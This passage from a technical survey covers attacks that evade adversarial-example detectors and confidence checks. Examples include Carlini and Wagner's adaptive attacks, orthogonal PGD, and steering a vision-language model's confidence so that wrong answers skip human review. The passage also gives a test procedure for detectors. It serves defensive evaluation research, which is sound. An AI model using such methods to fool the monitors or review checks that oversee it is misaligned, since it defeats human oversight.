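where y is the right label, s the detector's suspicion score and τ the alarm threshold.

The second condition can be easy to meet even when the detection rate is high. Suppose that many edited versions of a review flip its label and that the detector flags 95% of them. A standard attack stops at the first version it finds, so the detector catches it 95% of the time. An attacker who also checks the detector can discard flagged versions and keep searching. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 will pass. In practice the attacker may need more than 60, because versions of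 the same text resemble each other, but an attacker who sees the detector's score can also use it to guide the search.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites this principle as a reason to assume that attackers know the classifier that screens their posts. The assumption is realistic for WDR because Mosca and colleagues published their code. Zhu and colleagues assume a weaker attacker for RTD-Guard, one who uses standard tools such as TextFooler.

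### Evading the classifier and the detector together

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten image detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One of these six, which uses the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from FGSM and JSMA. Against the stronger CW attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

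When Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors with full knowledge of how each one worked, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the defences blurs the image before classifying it, much as a word-removal test disturbs a text. Blurring undid the attack on 80% of the CW images that had only just crossed the decision boundary. But blurring is a fixed calculation, so an informed attacker can treat it as one more layer of the classifier. Attacks on the classifier with blurring needed no larger changes than attacks on the unprotected classifier.

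The detector that held up best relies on randomness. It leaves dropout on and flags images whose predictions vary, as ADDMU later did for text. On CIFAR10, it caught 95% of images made with the standard CW attack. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed with knowledge of the detector failed, with 60% of the images still detected. If they had stopped there, the detector would have seemed fairly strong. They then looked for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. On CIFAR10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

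Keeping a trained detector secret may not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a defence on separate halves of the training data and attacked only one. The resulting images fooled the other copy 98% of the time.

Attacks designed with knowledge of the detector often fail because fooling the classifier and passing the detector are competing goals. An attack can lower the suspicion score far more than it needs to while the classifier still gives the right label. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack that avoids this problem and tests it on four image detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The limits are the most that any pixel could change on a scale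 of 0 to 255.

| Detector | What it examines | Attack success reported earlier | New attack, limit about 2.5 | New attack, limit about 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | traces of weaknesses planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | activity inside the classifier | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image first | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
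| SPAM | differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

The Sensitivity Inconsistency detector is the closest of the four to a score-swing test. It is based on the idea that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, where a small transformation changes the prediction. At the larger limit, 98% of the attacks still succeeded when the threshold was strict enough to flag half of all ordinary images.

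These attackers had full access to both models. Each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. The SPAM result is somewhat less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a different final classifier.

A defender can also train a detector on joint attacks, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does for images. The defender then needs to test the retrained detector with a new attack, since images that fooled the old version may not reveal the new one's weaknesses.

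### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting adversarial inputs is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to labeling them correctly.

The proof concerns a classifier that may raise an alarm instead of giving a label. This system is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly without an alarm and, for every changed version within distance ε, either raises an alarm or gives the right label. From it, one can build a classifier that never raises an alarm and still labels every version within ε/2 correctly:

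1. Run the original system on the incoming input x̂. If there is no alarm, return its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that raises no alarm, and return that input's label.

The search can always find an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and raises no alarm. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance, the original system correctly labels any input that doesn't raise an alarm.

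The new classifier is generally far too slow to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to do the search for a neural network. If distance in text is measured as the number of words changed, a system robust to any ten changed words would give a classifier robust to any five. With 50 possible replacements per word, a 43-word news item has about 300 trillion versions with exactly five changed words.

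Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. One claim was that a CIFAR10 detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a 20% false-alarm rate, with a classifier that got 5% of ordinary images wrong. Even if these errors never overlap, the system handles at least 56% of images correctly at the distance tested. The theorem then implies that a slow classifier exists that is right at least 56% of the time at half that distance, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of was right 10% of the time. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors he checked implied a classifier more robust than the best available.

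That doesn't prove the 12 claims false, since a very slow classifier might be more robust. Tramèr doubts it, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Passing the check doesn't prove a claim true either, since one of the two that passed was Roth and colleagues' noise test, which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken.

The theorem has two conditions that matter for text. First, the distance must obey the triangle inequality, because the proof adds the two halves. The number of changed words obeys it, but a rule that allows only near-synonyms may not. "Funny" is close to "odd" and "odd" is close to "abnormal", but "abnormal" is not a natural replacement for "funny" in a film review. Second, robustness here means that no successful evasion exists within the distance. A detector that falls short of this can still be useful if attackers can't find the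 evasions with the queries they have.

### Steering confidence without changing the answer

Low-confidence alarms, RTD-Guard, and ADDMU's random masking all depend on the classifier's probabilities. The same network computes the label, so an attacker who can influence the label can often influence the probabilities too.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) showed this for models that answer questions about images. They assumed a service that accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a person. Their attack changed each pixel by at most 8 on the 255-point scale and had to leave the model's whole answer unchanged. It lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones.

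The experiment covered seven measures of confidence, four models and three sets of questions. AUROC here is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. For each combination of model and question set, the median AUROC over the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and at most 0.09 after it, which means that wrong answers now usually got higher confidence than correct ones.

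To get this result, the attacker needs gradient access to the model, control of the image and knowledge of which answers are correct. An attacker who doesn't know which answers are correct can guess from the model's original confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two measures, and AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than chance.

The threshold was set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack got 84.8% of the previously rejected wrong answers accepted. When the attack directly targeted this check, the service would have been more accurate if it had accepted every answer than if it had used the check. This was true for all twelve pairs of model and question set.

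Training a measure to be more robust made it less informative. On one pair, light training gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Heavier training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it on clean images to 0.629. The measures were harder to attack on long answers, where two measures based on the model's internal state stayed above chance on two of the four models.

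Re-encoding the images as JPEG files at quality 50 gave partial protection, removing between a quarter and two-thirds of the range over which the attack could move confidence. The altered images also didn't transfer well between models. However, an attacker who expects the compression could allow for it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that another defence, randomised smoothing, seemed to work against a transferred attack but failed against an adaptive one in the cases they ran.

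### When confidence makes a classifier look robust

Extreme confidence can also mislead the person running the test. A classifier's confidence depends partly on its temperature T, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. With two classes and a margin m,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−m/T).

Lowering T raises the confidence without changing the predicted label. Suppose deleting a word lowers the margin from 4 to 2. At T = 1, the confidence falls from 98.2% to 88.1%, and an attacker can see that the word matters. At T = 0.1, the margins become 40 and 20, and both confidences round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The attacker sees no change and can't rank the words by importance, although the same edits would still flip the label.

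*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on DeBERTa with short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. In the table, accuracy is the share of reviews the classifier still labels correctly under attack. For the last column, the attacker restored a sensible temperature, searched for adversarial texts, and then used those texts on the overconfident classifier.

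| Attack | Normal confidence | Raised confidence | Raised confidence, attacker corrects for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

Almost all the apparent robustness disappears. Training can also produce apparent robustness by accident. One training method intended to make classifiers robust gave 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, but only 18.4% after the correction. Some gains remain after the correction. Training at a high temperature raised corrected accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by one point.

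An overconfident classifier also hides swings from detectors that use probabilities, such as FGWS and RTD-Guard. WDR could still detect them, but it would need retraining because its margins would all be ten times as large at T = 0.1.

### What might protect a text detector

Text gives attackers less freedom than images do, because they can't change a word by a tiny amount. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, argue that word changes therefore leave larger traces inside the network than pixel changes do. They trained a simple linear detector on the classifier's internal vector for each text and also tested it against an attacker who knew about it. They report that this attacker's attacks had only "a fraction of the original strength". The detector did poorly on images, which supports their argument. However, the detector doesn't measure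 score swings, and Raina and Gales designed the attack on it themselves. Several image detectors looked strong against their own designers' attacks until other researchers attacked them.

RedHerring, Rusert's attack that provokes false alarms, is the closest thing to an adaptive test of WDR. It inserts words next to influential ones, using the detector's score to choose words that raise an alarm while the classifier's label stays correct. The table gives the share of texts WDR flagged across three target classifiers for each dataset.

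| Texts | Flagged before the attack | Flagged after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 11–15% | 35–44% |
| IMDb | 9–20% | 25–40% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 23–45% | 84–94% |
| SST-2 | 26–43% | 88–95% |

An attacker with access to WDR's score can therefore change it greatly with ordinary words. This doesn't prove that the attacker can also evade WDR, because evasion requires flipping the label, which happens where margins are low, and low margins are the sign WDR uses to detect attacks. The attack is still harmful because it fills a moderator's queue with texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Rusert proposes an extra check on the classifier's confidence, which restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%. However, if the check dismisses alarms when the classifier is confident, it could also dismiss alarms on far-boundary examples.

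A service can make such searches harder by limiting or blocking anyone who submits hundreds of near-identical reviews. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries for an average IMDb review. If the attacker has to run a copy of WDR, checking it at each query would take about 245,000 runs of the classifier. Against a deployed service, the attacker only has to submit the 1,134 texts, and the service does the runs. Query limits won't stop an attacker who trains a copy of the system and searches offline, as Carlini and Wagner did with images.

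Hiding the scores may help too. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested a separate model that judged whether each answer was correct, and gave the attacker increasing access to it. The table shows the average AUROC for its judgements.

| Attacker's access to the separate model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| no attack | 0.66 |
| none, attack aimed only at the answering model | 0.57 |
| its yes-or-no decisions | 0.60 |
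| its scores | 0.48 |
| its gradients | 0.29 |

An attacker who saw only the detector's decisions had no clear advantage over one with no access, but seeing the scores let the attacker reduce the detector's judgements to about chance. These results come from images. If text detectors behave similarly, a service should return only "accepted" or "held for review". The number of queries was limited, so a patient attacker might do better with decisions alone.

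Random masks make the detector's response less predictable, but averaging removes much of that benefit. If the score from one randomly masked copy has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 100 copies, the number ADDMU uses for sentiment and news, has a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker can then see fairly small effects of an edit with a single query. Averaging fewer copies would hide more from the attacker but make the detector less accurate. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can average over as many masks as needed, which is how Carlini and Wagner overcame dropout.

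Discrete edits, query limits, hidden scores and random masks are all plausible protections, but there is little evidence that they work for score-swing detectors on text. RedHerring tests whether an attacker can trigger alarms, and most other recent tests use attacks that don't take the detector into account.

### A test procedure

The main result of a test should be the share of correctly classified texts for which the attacker gets a wrong label without being flagged. The detection rate alone can mislead. Suppose one attack on 1,000 correctly classified texts fools the classifier on 100 of them, and the detector flags none. Another attack on the same texts fools the classifier on 600, and the detector flags half. The second attack has a detection rate of 50%, compared with 0% for the first, but it produces 300 undetected wrong labels instead of 100.

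The following steps would give a much better picture of a text detector than the usual benchmark:

1. Set the alarm threshold on clean texts and keep it fixed. Report results at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the detection rate at 1%.
2. Attack the classifier without the detector. If the attacks often fail, correct the temperature and try again, so that extreme confidence doesn't pass for robustness.
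3. Test attacks that the detector didn't see in training, including strong ones and ones that make a different kind of edit. A detector trained on synonyms should also face inserted words and rewritten sentences.
4. Continue the attacks past the label flip to confidences of 0.9 and 0.99, and report each level separately.
5. Spread the change over more words, limiting how much any one edit may move the margin. Have people check that the edited texts still mean the same, because many small edits can add up to a different review.
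6. Give the attacker the detector's score and count a success only when the label is wrong and no alarm is raised. Repeat this with access to the alarms alone and with a separately trained copy. Increase the number of queries until success levels off, and try more than one way of balancing the two goals. Publish the code as well, so that others can try. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the code was not available.
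7. Run the detector at the same threshold on clean texts from a new source, because false-alarm rates can drift. Then attack those texts too. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied worked on handwritten digits largely because the images have blank borders, which attacks had disturbed. On CIFAR10, whose photographs have no such borders, they found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial images.
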